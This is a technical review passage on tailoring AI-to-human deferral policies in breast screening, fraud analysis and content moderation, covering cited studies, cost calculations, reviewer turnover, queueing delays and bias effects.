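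Cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7), and the recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) was about the same. Radiologists still read the examinations that the AI marked as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, the AI would have handled 56.7% of examinations alone (its coverage), detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. But 20 cancers that radiologists found in the AI group would have been missed at that screening.

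In the British National Health Service, Google's mammography AI uses a separate threshold for each screening service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested it at two services without letting it affect patients' care. They set the thresholds from older data and reviewed them after about two weeks.

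| Service and period | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The target was an AI recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's. The change met this target at the first service but not at the second. Much of the original error may have come from the eight-year gap between the data used to set the thresholds and the new test. In the team's earlier data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women screened on a newer machine and 6.3% on an older machine from the same company. A service may therefore need to adjust its policy after buying new equipment, even if its readers stay the same.

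None of these three programmes describes a threshold fitted to an individual reader. None lets the AI clear or recall a patient on its own, so the deferral CoDoC simulates goes further than their current practice. In Sweden, tailoring would currently mean changing which radiologists need a second reader and on which cases.

### Rotas and reading volumes

Double reading makes it harder to tailor deferral to one radiologist, because the final decision depends on two people and sometimes on a consensus meeting. The 119 radiologists in the German study worked in 547 different pairs across 12 sites, or about 46 per site. Each pair read mammograms from 844 women on average. At the study's detection rate of 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about five cancers per pair, far too few to fit a policy to each one.

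Fitting a policy to one radiologist is more realistic, but only for those who read many cases. At the Swedish reading centre, 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year, three read between 1,000 and 3,000, and one read about 700. That last radiologist would need more than seven years to read as many cases as any of the 12 reads in one.

Records from ordinary work can also be biased. Some German radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations marked as normal and other software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function, so their results with AI came disproportionately from easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues had to adjust their statistical analysis for this. A site that fitted tailored policies would face the same problem for each reader.

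Locums and remote radiologists are the hardest to tailor a deferral policy to. A locum may leave before the hospital has a useful record of their readings, and a remote reading company may assign the next scan to someone the hospital has never worked with. Either kind of radiologist could bring results from an earlier employer, but the hospital would also need the true outcomes and the old images, so that it could run its own AI model on them.

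### The delay before a site knows who was right

False alarms come to light quickly. In Germany, women without cancer typically complete their follow-up examinations within two weeks. A missed cancer can take years to appear, and British researchers wait 39 months to include cancers found at the next three-yearly screening. The Swedish trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its main result, on cancers diagnosed between screenings, in January 2026.

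In the British data, 2,001 of 115,973 women (1.7%) were diagnosed with cancer within the 39 months. The original screening found 876 of those cancers, another 336 appeared between screenings, and the next screening found 789. A site that judged its readers after a few months would not know about 56% of the cancers, though some of those may have been invisible or absent when the readers examined the first images.

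A reader who handles 5,000 cases a year sees about 86 women who will be diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. If the reader detects 44% of them, as the first readers did in the British data, the 95% margin of error on their sensitivity estimated from one year of cases is about 10 percentage points. The margin on specificity is about 0.6 points, because the reader sees far more healthy women.

A policy tailored using false alarms alone, without waiting for cancer outcomes, would favour a reader who recalls very few women, even if that reader does so by missing cancers. Kelly and colleagues used recall rates as a temporary guide because the cancer outcomes were not yet available. That is reasonable for correcting an AI threshold that is clearly too low, but it is a poor basis for deciding which radiologist should receive more cases.

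### Changing an authorised device

A tailored policy needs updates when the reader changes, and some of those updates may need a regulator's approval. Kelly and colleagues expect screening AI to need continuous monitoring under new frameworks that include predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and the regulator can approve the plan before the manufacturer makes the changes.

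Authorised products change in use. The German system, which has the CE mark required for sale in the European Union, went through ten software updates during the 20-month study, and its AI models changed three times. None of the model updates used data from the study. Each new model can alter which cases a reader handles better than the AI, so a site would have to recheck every tailored policy. The site could do this without new readings by running the new model on old images that the reader had judged without AI help.

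CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged, but a regulator may well treat CoDoC as a medical device too, because software that decides whether a doctor sees a scan affects the patient's diagnosis. A separate deferral policy for each of the 16 Swedish radiologists would mean testing and monitoring 16 versions instead of one. If the regulator accepted a plan that set out the fitting procedure and limits on the thresholds, it could reduce that work.

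### An estimate for one radiologist

The figures from these programmes give a rough estimate of how long a radiologist must stay for tailoring to be worthwhile. If a site wants as many cases as CoDoC used to fit its British policy (12,169), a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year needs 2.4 years to supply them, and the last outcomes arrive 39 months later. A newcomer's tailored policy would therefore be ready 5.7 years after they start. By then, the readings behind it would be 4.5 years old on average, and the radiologist's accuracy may have changed.

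The whole Swedish centre could collect the same number of readings in about ten weeks. It would also have to wait for the outcomes, but a site-level policy can use old readings by people who have since left. A policy tailored to a radiologist who joined within the past 39 months can use only the outcomes that arrive early.

None of the studies measured how much tailoring would add to a site-level policy. A generous assumption is that it would add 0.9 points of specificity, as much as CoDoC added for the average reader. This would spare about 44 healthy women a year from being recalled. If the site switches to the site-level policy when the radiologist leaves, the total number of recalls avoided depends on how long the radiologist stays, as follows.

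| Time the radiologist stays | Time with a tailored policy | Recalls avoided in total | Recalls avoided per year of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | none | 0 | 0 |
| 8 years | 2.3 years | about 100 | 13 |
| 10 years | 4.3 years | about 190 | 19 |
| 20 years | 14.3 years | about 630 | 32 |

The site could avoid most of the wait by asking a new radiologist to read old mammograms with known outcomes. CoDoC estimates its distributions separately for women with and without cancer, so the test set can have a larger share of cancers than normal screening does. It might include 243 cancers, as in the British training set, and 2,200 healthy cases, about enough to measure specificity to within 0.9 points. At $10 a reading, roughly the price in the chest X-ray experiment with 140 radiologists, this would cost about $24,400. The radiologist would have to do as many readings as they normally do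 in half a year.

Assuming each avoided recall is worth $500, the policy saves $22,000 a year and pays for itself in about 13 months. The radiologist would then need to stay a little over a year and a half, including the time spent on the old cases. But if tailoring adds only 0.09 points of specificity, the policy takes 11 years to pay for itself. The result also depends on radiologists reading a test set as they read real patients' scans, but they may be more suspicious when they know that cancer is common in the set.

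Mismatch can do more harm than these savings suggest, because it may cause missed cancers. Suppose a stand-in works under the radiologist's policy and sensitivity falls by 5.4 points, the average amount CoDoC added for each British reader. Over a year's cases, this would mean between four and five more missed cancers. The break-even mismatch share is 32% of shifts if a missed cancer is as bad as 20 unnecessary recalls, and 9% if it is as bad as 100.

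Based on these figures, tailoring makes the most sense for a permanent, high-volume radiologist whose profile clearly differs from their colleagues', at a site where the software returns to the site-level policy whenever someone else logs in.

### Better models leave less to gain

A better AI model can remove the benefit of deferral, as it has with the two strongest tuberculosis products. The same may be starting to happen in breast screening, at least for some women. Among women attending for the first time, Google's system recalled 7.1%, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and found slightly more cancers. A reader would have to be much better than average to improve on the system's results for these women.

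On later screenings, the system found more cancers than the readers but also recalled more women, so human judgement could still help. Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with AI. The combination found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, but it missed 40 that they had found. Deferral can therefore help even when a model is better on average, if a site can tell which cases the model is likely to get wrong.

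The gap between AI and doctors is much larger in a recent test of general diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, while generalist physicians with reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. With gaps this wide, a separate deferral policy would be worthwhile for few doctors.

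However, the AI and the physicians asked for information and ordered tests in simulated cases on a computer. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the test did not establish how patients would fare, and Microsoft plans a hospital study. The physicians were also generalists. A hospital would usually send such difficult cases to specialists, who might outperform the AI in their own fields. A hospital considering tailored deferral would need to compare the AI with those specialists on its own patients.

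## Fraud review teams with absences and limited capacity

In fraud detection, a model screens every purchase or account application, and a fixed team of analysts reviews the small share that looks suspicious. In Leitão and colleagues' example, thousands of purchases arrive each day and analysts review about 5% of them, usually the hardest. When analysts are away, the model may have to decide their cases.

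A jointly trained classifier is likely to do this badly because it has specialised in the other cases. Leitão and colleagues warn about this brittleness. Joint training also rules out the common practice of showing analysts the model's score during review, because the score would mean little on the cases they receive.

### Training the classifier first

Their proposed remedy is to train a general classifier on all cases, leave it unchanged, and fit only the assignment rule to the analysts. When an analyst leaves, the company refits the rule and keeps the classifier. The classifier can also learn from purchases that no analyst reviewed. Joint training usually needs an analyst's decision on every training case, and some methods for teams need every analyst's decision. If all $n$ analysts reviewed the same cases, the team would get through only $1/n$ as many as it would by dividing them up.

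Training the classifier separately gives up the gain from specialising in the cases analysts don't review. Suppose that 5,000 purchases arrive each day and analysts review 250 of them. A general classifier is right on 98% of the other 4,750 and 70% of the 250, while a jointly trained one is right on 98.5% and 50%. The jointly trained classifier makes about 24 fewer errors on a normal day and about 26 more on a day without analysts, so it makes fewer errors overall unless the analysts are away nearly half the time. If specialisation adds only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy on the 4,750, that limit falls to about 5% of days. A flexible classifier that can already fit both groups of cases gains little from ignoring one of them, so separate training is usually the safer choice for it.

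### How DeCCaF assigns cases

In 2024, Leitão and other Feedzai researchers applied this remedy in DeCCaF, a system described in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. DeCCaF starts with a classifier that estimates the probability that a flagged application is fraudulent.

A second model estimates the probability that a given analyst would decide the case correctly, based on the case and the analyst's identity. Training it requires only one analyst's decision and the true answer for each past case. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn from everyone's decisions that a certain kind of application is hard, and still learn where one analyst differs from the others.

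Missed fraud costs more than a false alarm, so the researchers give fraudulent cases more weight when training both models. In their main setting, one missed fraud costs as much as about 18 false alarms.

The last component is an optimiser that assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's alerts. Write $A_{ia}=1$ if decision-maker $a$ gets case $i$, and 0 otherwise. The optimiser solves

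$$\max_A\sum_{i}\sum_{a}\hat P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{ia}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a A_{ia}=1,\qquad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_j,$$

where $H_j$ is the number of cases that analyst $j$ can review in the batch. The first constraint gives each case to exactly one decision-maker, and the second fills each analyst's quota. The company sets the quotas for each batch, so it can set an absent analyst's quota to zero without retraining anything. On the researchers' computer, running the optimiser for more than a minute brought no significant improvement.

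The published formula counts every case equally, although more is at stake in some than in others. At the main cost ratio, an application with a 50% chance of fraud has about seven times as much at stake as one with a 2% chance. The optimiser could therefore use a good analyst's time on a case where an error would do little harm.

### Why the best analyst should not get every case

Suppose two analysts can each review 50 alerts a day, and 50 easy alerts and 50 hard ones arrive. Analyst 1 is right on 98% of the easy alerts and 90% of the hard ones. Analyst 2 is right on 96% of the easy alerts and 60% of the hard ones. A rule that sends each alert to the most accurate analyst with time left will give analyst 1 the first 50 alerts, whether they are easy or hard.

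| Rule | Analyst 1 reviews | Analyst 2 reviews | Errors per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available analyst, easy alerts arrive first | 50 easy | 50 hard | 21 |
| Best available analyst, alerts arrive in mixed order | 25 easy, 25 hard | 25 easy, 25 hard | 14 |
| Assign the whole day's alerts together | 50 hard | 50 easy | 7 |

Analyst 1 is better on all alerts, by 2 points on easy ones and 30 points on hard ones. The team makes the fewest errors when analyst 1 reviews only the hard alerts.

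This arrangement gives analyst 1 a higher error rate than analyst 2 (10% versus 4%), so a routine performance review could be unfair. The DeCCaF paper suggests periodically giving everyone some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and supply new training data.

### Results with simulated analysts

The DeCCaF experiments used synthetic fraud analysts and a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, modelled on real ones. Each team had nine analysts, whose chance of error depended on the application's details and on a model's score. The training data contained about 2,900 decisions per analyst, from a period when alerts went to analysts at random.

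The six settings, each with its own team, combined two rates at which the first model wrongly flagged legitimate applications with three cost ratios. The nine analysts and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud counted as 1, so costs are comparable only within a row.

| Legitimate applications flagged | False alarms as costly as one missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate model per analyst | DeCCaF |
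|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 18 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 18 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The researchers report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, close to the reduction calculated from the table for the comparison with separate models. Compared with random assignment, the reduction ranged from 1% to 19%. In the table's first row, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs, so that result is inconclusive.

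A shortage of examples of missed fraud may explain the first row, since analysts in that setting missed fraud in 0.3% of their decisions, or about nine times in a record of 2,900. In both settings with the highest cost of missed fraud, the model of the analysts was worse than chance at ranking their decisions by how likely they were to be right. Yet in one of them, DeCCaF cut costs by 15% compared with random assignment. That gain probably came from choosing which cases the classifier should decide, not from knowing the analysts' individual strengths.

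The experiments also didn't include a shared policy as a baseline, so they don't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing between analysts. The researchers drew the analysts' average costs from a range centred on the classifier's cost. This choice favoured DeCCaF because, by the gain formula, tailoring helps most when the model is about as good as the average reviewer.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Feedzai experiment, came closer to the missing comparison. It simulated 50 analysts reviewing the same kind of applications. The simplest rule used only the model's score. It declined the applications with the highest scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random, and accepted the rest. With all types of analysts in the pool, this rule beat individual assignment in all 16 settings. Individual assignment of whole batches cost 1% to 5% more than the rule,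 perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds. Individual batch assignment did better than the rule, by up to 5%, when every analyst followed a simpler pattern, such as relying heavily on the model's score.

Alves and colleagues also tested absences by removing half the analysts from each batch. When analysts could review up to half the applications, absences raised the cost of whole-batch individual assignment by about 2% and the cost of the simple rule by less than 1%. When analysts could review only a fifth of the applications, absences had no clear effect. The DeCCaF experiments varied each analyst's quota but did not remove any analysts. Neither study tested the harder case for a tailored policy, which is adding a new analyst with no record.

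### Missing answers and workload limits

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, handle incomplete records by alternating between two steps. They estimate the missing answers and which decision-maker suits each case, then refit the assignment rule, the classifier and a model of each person to those estimates.

In a test on CIFAR-100 photographs with two simulated annotators, the method's accuracy, averaged over every division of work between people and the model, was 75.4 with complete records. With 70% of answers missing, it fell to 71.2, compared with 67.7 for a simpler method that used only the recorded answers. A fraud team's records are even less complete. If nine analysts each review different cases, 89% of the possible answers are missing.

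The method also lets a company set a minimum and maximum share of work for each person. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with real annotators' labels on Chaoyang, a set of tissue images. One of the three annotators was right 99% of the time. Without limits, this person received 46% of the images and the system was 97.4% accurate. When the three annotators shared the work equally, each received 26% of the images and the system was 96.4% accurate. The researchers doubt that the extra accuracy justifies the load, especially since overwork could make the best annotator less accurate.

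On another image set, MiceBone, dividing the work equally gave better results than setting no limits. Its eight annotators were each correct roughly 80% to 85% of the time, and the one who looked best in the training data was not the best in the test. The annotator who looked best also changed with the number of missing answers. When people are this similar, luck partly determines who looks best and therefore who would get most of the work without limits.

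### How more reviewers can weaken the classifier

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard joint training can produce a worse deferral system as the team grows. An ideal system should never get worse when reviewers are added, because it can ignore them.

The cause is the way this training divides the total score. The denominator of each answer's share, which is $1+p$ with one reviewer, grows with every reviewer added. With $J$ reviewers who are right with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_J$, answer $k$'s share is

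$$\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}p_j}.$$

Suppose a case has a 60% chance of being fraud and every analyst is right 80% of the time. With one analyst, the shares for "fraud" and "legitimate" are 33% and 22%, a gap of 11 points. With nine analysts, they are 7.3% and 4.9%, a gap of 2.4 points. "Fraud" still has the higher share, so a classifier with unlimited data would rank the two correctly, but the smaller gap makes one with limited data more likely to confuse them.

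In a test on ImageNet photographs, Liu and colleagues added simulated specialists in different dog breeds. Going from 4 to 20 specialists raised the system's error rate from 42.7% to 48.0% with one standard method and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another. The effect was smaller with the MiceBone annotators: going from two to eight raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the first method, and the share of images the model decided itself fell from 61% to 44%.

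The remedy, PiCCE, credits only one reviewer for each training case: among those who were right, the one the network currently scores highest. The denominator then never exceeds 2, and the gap in the nine-analyst example returns to about 10 points. With PiCCE, the MiceBone error rate fell from 15.2% to 13.4% as the team grew from two to eight.

PiCCE chooses among several people's answers to the same case, but a fraud team rarely has more than one. Training the classifier separately, as DeCCaF does, should be a simpler way to avoid the problem, because the number of analysts then doesn't affect how the classifier learns. Liu and colleagues did not include separately trained systems in their comparison.

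### Reviews that produce labels use up the same team

All these methods depend on knowing who was right. Fraud teams often don't find out, because once an analyst declines a purchase, no one learns whether it was fraudulent. When teams do find out, it may be late, through a customer dispute or an investigation.

A company can use analysts' time to gather better evidence. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, simulated a system in which the model may decide a group of cases only while recent random audits support it. On three financial-crime datasets, assuming no change in fraud over time, the model decided 84%, 67% and 81% of cases. But the analysts' total workload was 24%, 46% and 43% of all cases, because they also audited some of the model's decisions. In the third dataset, audits took more of their time than the cases the model could not decide. Deng studied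 when to trust the model, but a company that wants to measure individual analysts would need similar checks on their decisions, which would take up some of the same hours.

Absences also make each review more expensive. Wang and Rachev (2026) argue in *Operating Imperfect AI* that when a team has a fixed size, the real cost of deferring a case is the delay it causes for others. A formula from Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, gives a simple estimate of this cost. If each waiting case costs $c$ per hour and the team has a probability $\mu$ of finishing one case each hour, adding a case to a queue of $b$ cases adds $c(b+1)/\mu$ in waiting costs, provided no other cases arrive. At $1 an hour per case, with ten cases waiting and a team that always finishes one an hour, the added cost is $11. If absences halve the team's speed, the added cost rises to $22,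 so the system should defer fewer cases even if the remaining analysts are as accurate as before.

### Turnover and labels in a team of nine

Suppose analysts stay for 18 months on average and the company takes one month to adjust its policy after each replacement. With one reviewer, every reviewed case is mismatched for one month in 18. In a team of nine, someone leaves every two months on average, and each departure affects a ninth of the cases for a month. Either way, an average of 5.6% of reviewed cases are mismatched. In the worst month, however, mismatch affects all reviewed cases with one reviewer but normally only 11% with nine. A team therefore makes it easier to meet a limit on errors in any single month, but it does not raise the average saving.

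Each analyst in a team also builds up a record more slowly than a single reviewer would. If the site reviews 400 cases a month and fitting a person's policy takes 400 answers, a single reviewer provides enough in one month, but each analyst in a team of nine needs nine months. If the company uses a shared policy until then, tailored policies are in use for 17 of the first 18 months with a single reviewer, compared with nine for the team. At the two-reviewer site's rate of 20 errors avoided per 400 cases, tailoring would avoid an average of 10 errors a month over that period, down from about 19 with a single reviewer. Buying the answers would avoid the wait, but set-up would cost nine times as much as for one reviewer.

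Learning online does not remove this problem. Dang and colleagues proved a limit on extra losses that grows with the number of available options to the power of 1.5. A yes-or-no decision has three options with one analyst (yes, no or defer) and 11 with nine analysts, so the main part of the limit is about seven times as large with nine.

Unlike a single reviewer, a team can reduce errors by moving cases between the people on duty. In the two-analyst example, this prevented 7 to 14 errors a day. The company could get most of that reduction by knowing only which alerts were hard and which analyst was better at them. It could learn which alerts were hard from the whole team's record, including the decisions of analysts who had left.

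## Content moderation

Social media platforms receive far more posts than people can read. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023 of about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer. Usually, a model scores each post for likely harm, and the platform removes posts above an upper threshold, leaves up those below a lower one and sends the rest to a person. This confidence-only deferral works the same way whichever reviewer is on duty.

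### Queues by language, market and policy area

The platform still has to decide which reviewer gets each post. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook did this. The software sorted posts into queues by language, market (the region a post came from), type of content and suspected violation, so one queue might hold possible hate speech from a single country. Each reviewer's skills, such as knowing a language, determined which queues they could work on. When a reviewer became free, the system chose a queue and gave them the most important post in it.

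Routing posts by language tailors deferral to a group of reviewers. If a Portuguese-speaking reviewer resigns, another Portuguese speaker can take over the same queue, and no new deferral policy has to be fitted. Routing by language also accounts for what is probably the largest difference between reviewers, because someone who can't read a post can hardly judge it.

Moving a queue to another group of reviewers can still slow decisions. Makhijani and colleagues simulated moving one queue from reviewers in India and the Philippines to reviewers in Texas. Total review work rose only from 1,601 hours to 1,653, but the reviewers had 1,660 hours available, so their spare time fell from 59 hours to 7. The average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

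Makhijani and colleagues mention matching each post to the best individual reviewer only as an idea for future work, and warn that it would slow down decisions. A standard queueing calculation illustrates the delay. Suppose ten reviewers are each busy 90% of the time, and posts arrive at random. If the reviewers share one queue, a post takes on average 1.7 times as long as a single review, including the wait. If every post has to wait for one named reviewer, the average rises to 10 times. The delay would be smaller if the system waited until a reviewer became free and then picked a suitable post from the common queue.

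### Why the right choice depends on the queue

A harmful post can do damage while it waits for review, and each post that joins the queue delays others. Lykouris and Weng therefore argue against fixed thresholds. Their method, BACID, sends a post to review only if the harm a review would prevent outweighs the delay to other posts.

Write $r_k$ for the expected loss per hour if the model decides a post of type $k$ without review, $\ell_k$ for the number of hours people will keep viewing the post, and $Q_k$ for the number of posts of that type already waiting. With a constant $\beta$ that sets the importance of errors relative to delay, the rule is to send the post to review when

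$$\beta\,r_k\,\ell_k>Q_k.$$

The loss $r_k$ depends on how much posts of the same type vary, as well as on how close they are to the borderline. Suppose half the posts of one type do 1 unit of harm and the other half do 1 unit of good. The model can only guess, and its expected loss is 0.5 units per post. Suppose 80% of the posts of a second type do 10 units of good and 20% do 20 units of harm. The model should leave these posts up, because they do more good than harm on average, but its expected loss is 4 units per post. Reviewing the second type is therefore worth eight times as much, although a threshold based on average harm would prioritise the first type for review.

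Lykouris and Weng assume that every reviewer is always right, so only the number of reviewers matters. The rule can account for who the reviewer is by subtracting the reviewer's expected loss from the model's. Suppose the model's expected loss on a post is 20 units and each waiting post adds 1 unit of delay. If one reviewer's expected loss is 8 units and another's is 16, their reviews reduce the loss by 12 and 4 units respectively, before counting delay.

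| Posts already waiting | More accurate reviewer on duty | Less accurate reviewer on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Send to review | Send to review |
| 8 | Send to review | Model decides |
| 25 | Model decides | Model decides |

The reviewer's identity changes the decision only in the middle row. Both reviewers are worth using when the queue is short, and neither is when it is very long. A policy tailored during a quiet month could therefore lead to the wrong decisions during an election, even with the same reviewer on duty.

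If posts stay in circulation four times as long, the proven limit on BACID's average extra loss doubles, whereas the extra loss from leaving everything to the model or everything to people can quadruple. The system learns the truth about a post only if it sends that post to review, so a second version of the method sends some posts mainly for what their labels will teach the model. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' hours.

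### A simulated reviewer whose accuracy depends on dialect

Early research on deferral in moderation focused on differences in accuracy and ignored queues. In a 2020 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used 24,783 tweets that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Software identified tweets that were probably in African-American English (AAE). In one version, a simulated reviewer knew the answer for 75% of AAE tweets and 90% of other tweets and guessed on the rest, so it was right on about 83% of AAE tweets and 93% of the others.

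The classifier alone was right on 89.5% of tweets, between the reviewer's accuracy rates on the two dialects. With deferral, the system reached 92.9%. A simpler method, which estimated the classifier's and the reviewer's confidence separately, reached 92.4%. A rule given the reviewer's true accuracy on each dialect reached only 93.2%, so a better learning method could have added little.

Mozannar and Sontag did not replace the reviewer, but their figures allow an estimate of the effect. In *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) classified about 36% of the posts in the same collection as AAE. If the classifier is equally accurate on both dialects, a tailored policy that sends the reviewer everything except AAE gains 2.4 percentage points over the classifier alone. The same policy loses 4.0 points if a reviewer with the opposite strengths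 takes over. Tailoring then breaks even at a mismatch share of 38%, close to the 40% at the two-reviewer site.

The experiment also showed that deferral can make a system more biased. Bias here is the difference between the two dialects in how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The gap was 22.6 points for the classifier and 3 points for a reviewer who was equally accurate on both dialects. When the simpler method combined the classifier with this reviewer, the gap rose to 44.9 points. With a reviewer who was less accurate on tweets outside AAE, the combined gap was 15.1 points. The combined system's bias depends on which tweets the classifier and the reviewer each decide, so a platform has to measure it again whenever it changes the deferral policy or the reviewer.

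### What 170 real people added

Keswani and colleagues extended deferral to several moderators at once. For each post, their system gives the classifier and every moderator a weight between 0 and 1. It flags the post if the weights of those who call it offensive add up to more than 0.5. Training adjusts the classifier and the weights together.

The first simulation used 20 moderators, 15 of them less accurate on posts in African American English and five less accurate on other posts. The system was right on 92% of posts, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. A version that minimised errors on whichever dialect had the higher error rate reached 98%. An older crowdsourcing method reached 96% without matching moderators to dialects, but it gave every post to the most accurate moderators, so a few people would have to do all the work.

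The researchers then paid 170 crowd workers to judge 1,471 real posts, with about ten answers per post. The workers' accuracy ranged from 38% to 98%.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average individual worker | 77% |
| Classifier alone | 78% |
| Classifier and workers, with learned weights | 85% |
| Majority vote of the workers who judged the post | 87% |

The learned weights clearly improved on the classifier, but there is no sign that they did better than a simple majority vote. When the researchers limited how many workers the system could consult, it needed about 60 to match the classifier. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to each worker having given too few answers for the system to tell them apart.

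The data also provide little evidence that individual workers are better at judging one dialect than the other. Of the 170 workers, 92 were more accurate on posts outside AAE, by an average of 8.5 points, and 75 were more accurate on AAE posts, by an average of 7.1 points. But each worker judged only 50 to 100 posts, so luck alone would produce an average difference of 7 to 9 points between the dialects if every worker were equally good at both. The differences between workers in overall accuracy are much too large to be luck. A platform could use them to find weak reviewers, but these data give it no basis for routing posts by dialect.

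Keswani and colleagues recognised that adding a new moderator might mean retraining the system. They suggested dividing posts into areas of expertise, training the system on those areas, and assigning each newcomer to one. This arrangement would resemble the skills and queues Facebook already used.

### Estimating reviewers' errors without known answers

Facebook modeled individual reviewers in a production system called CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters). The system combines several people's judgments of the same content and estimates how certain the result is (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, *CLARA*, 2020). For each reviewer, it estimates a confusion matrix, a table of how often the reviewer gives each answer for each true answer. It does this without knowing the true answers.

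A simplified case shows how this is possible. Suppose three reviewers answer the same yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently, and are equally accurate on both kinds of post. If reviewer $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, reviewers $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their rate of agreement $g_{ij}$ is therefore

$$g_{ij}=a_ia_j+(1-a_i)(1-a_j),\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2g_{ij}-1=(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1).$$

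Three reviewers give three rates of agreement, which are enough to find the three accuracies. For the first reviewer,

$$2a_1-1=\sqrt{\frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}}.$$

If reviewers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of posts, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{0.48\times0.32/0.24}=0.8$, so reviewer 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for reviewer 2 and 70% for reviewer 3. It assumes that reviewers are right more often than not, because three reviewers who were usually wrong could agree at exactly the same rates.

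CLARA handles the general case, in which a reviewer may be better at spotting violations than at clearing harmless posts. It samples plausible true answers given the current confusion matrices, then samples plausible matrices given those answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It can also use a model's score as evidence.

*Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement by certainty estimation* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook used certainty estimates to decide when to ask for another review. Suppose half the posts in a queue break the rules, and two reviewers are right 90% and 80% of the time. If both call a post a violation, there is a 97% chance they are right, and the platform can stop there. If they disagree, the more accurate reviewer has only a 69% chance of being right, so a third opinion may be worthwhile. In production, this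 approach saved up to 20% of reviews compared with majority voting.

Neither description mentions using the confusion matrices to choose who reviews a post. Facebook used the matrices to combine answers, measure reviewers' performance and estimate how common violations were. The QUEST paper, published a year later, cites CLARA but still lists individual matching as future work.

### A production model that came closer to tailoring

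Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, later deployed a more detailed model named Theodon. Nguyen, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, explain that it estimates each reviewer's sensitivity $\psi(s)$ and specificity $\phi(s)$ at every value $s$ of a classifier's score. It also estimates $\theta(s)$, the probability that a post with that score breaks the rules. These are all the quantities that a tailored deferral policy needs. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the optimal rule is to defer when

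$$\theta(s)\,\psi(s)+\big(1-\theta(s)\big)\,\phi(s)\;\ge\;\max\big(\theta(s),\,1-\theta(s)\big).$$

Suppose 30% of posts with a certain score break the rules. Leaving them all up is right 70% of the time. A reviewer who catches 70% of violations and clears 90% of harmless posts would be right 84% of the time, so the system should defer. A reviewer who catches 50% of violations and clears 75% of harmless posts would be right 67.5% of the time, so the system should decide.

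Meta used Theodon to monitor reviewers, measure violations and correct the classifier's scores. The paper does not describe using it to route posts, which would be hard because each post typically received at most three labels and violations often made up less than 0.1% of all content. In a public dataset of film reviews, even the person who supplied the most labels had almost none at some scores, so their accuracy at those scores could not be estimated directly.

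Theodon fills these gaps by assuming that accuracy changes smoothly with the score and that a typical reviewer has sensitivity and specificity of about 80%. Like the shrinkage of radiologists' scores, these assumptions are sensible for monitoring, but a deferral policy based on them would treat reviewers with few labels almost the same.

### When the true answer is another person's opinion

In breast screening, a biopsy can eventually show which radiologist was right, but a platform usually has to compare a moderator's decision with an auditor's, an appeal reviewer's or a majority vote. A deferral policy fitted to these comparisons predicts which moderators will agree with those judgments, and they may not be the ones who apply the rules correctly.

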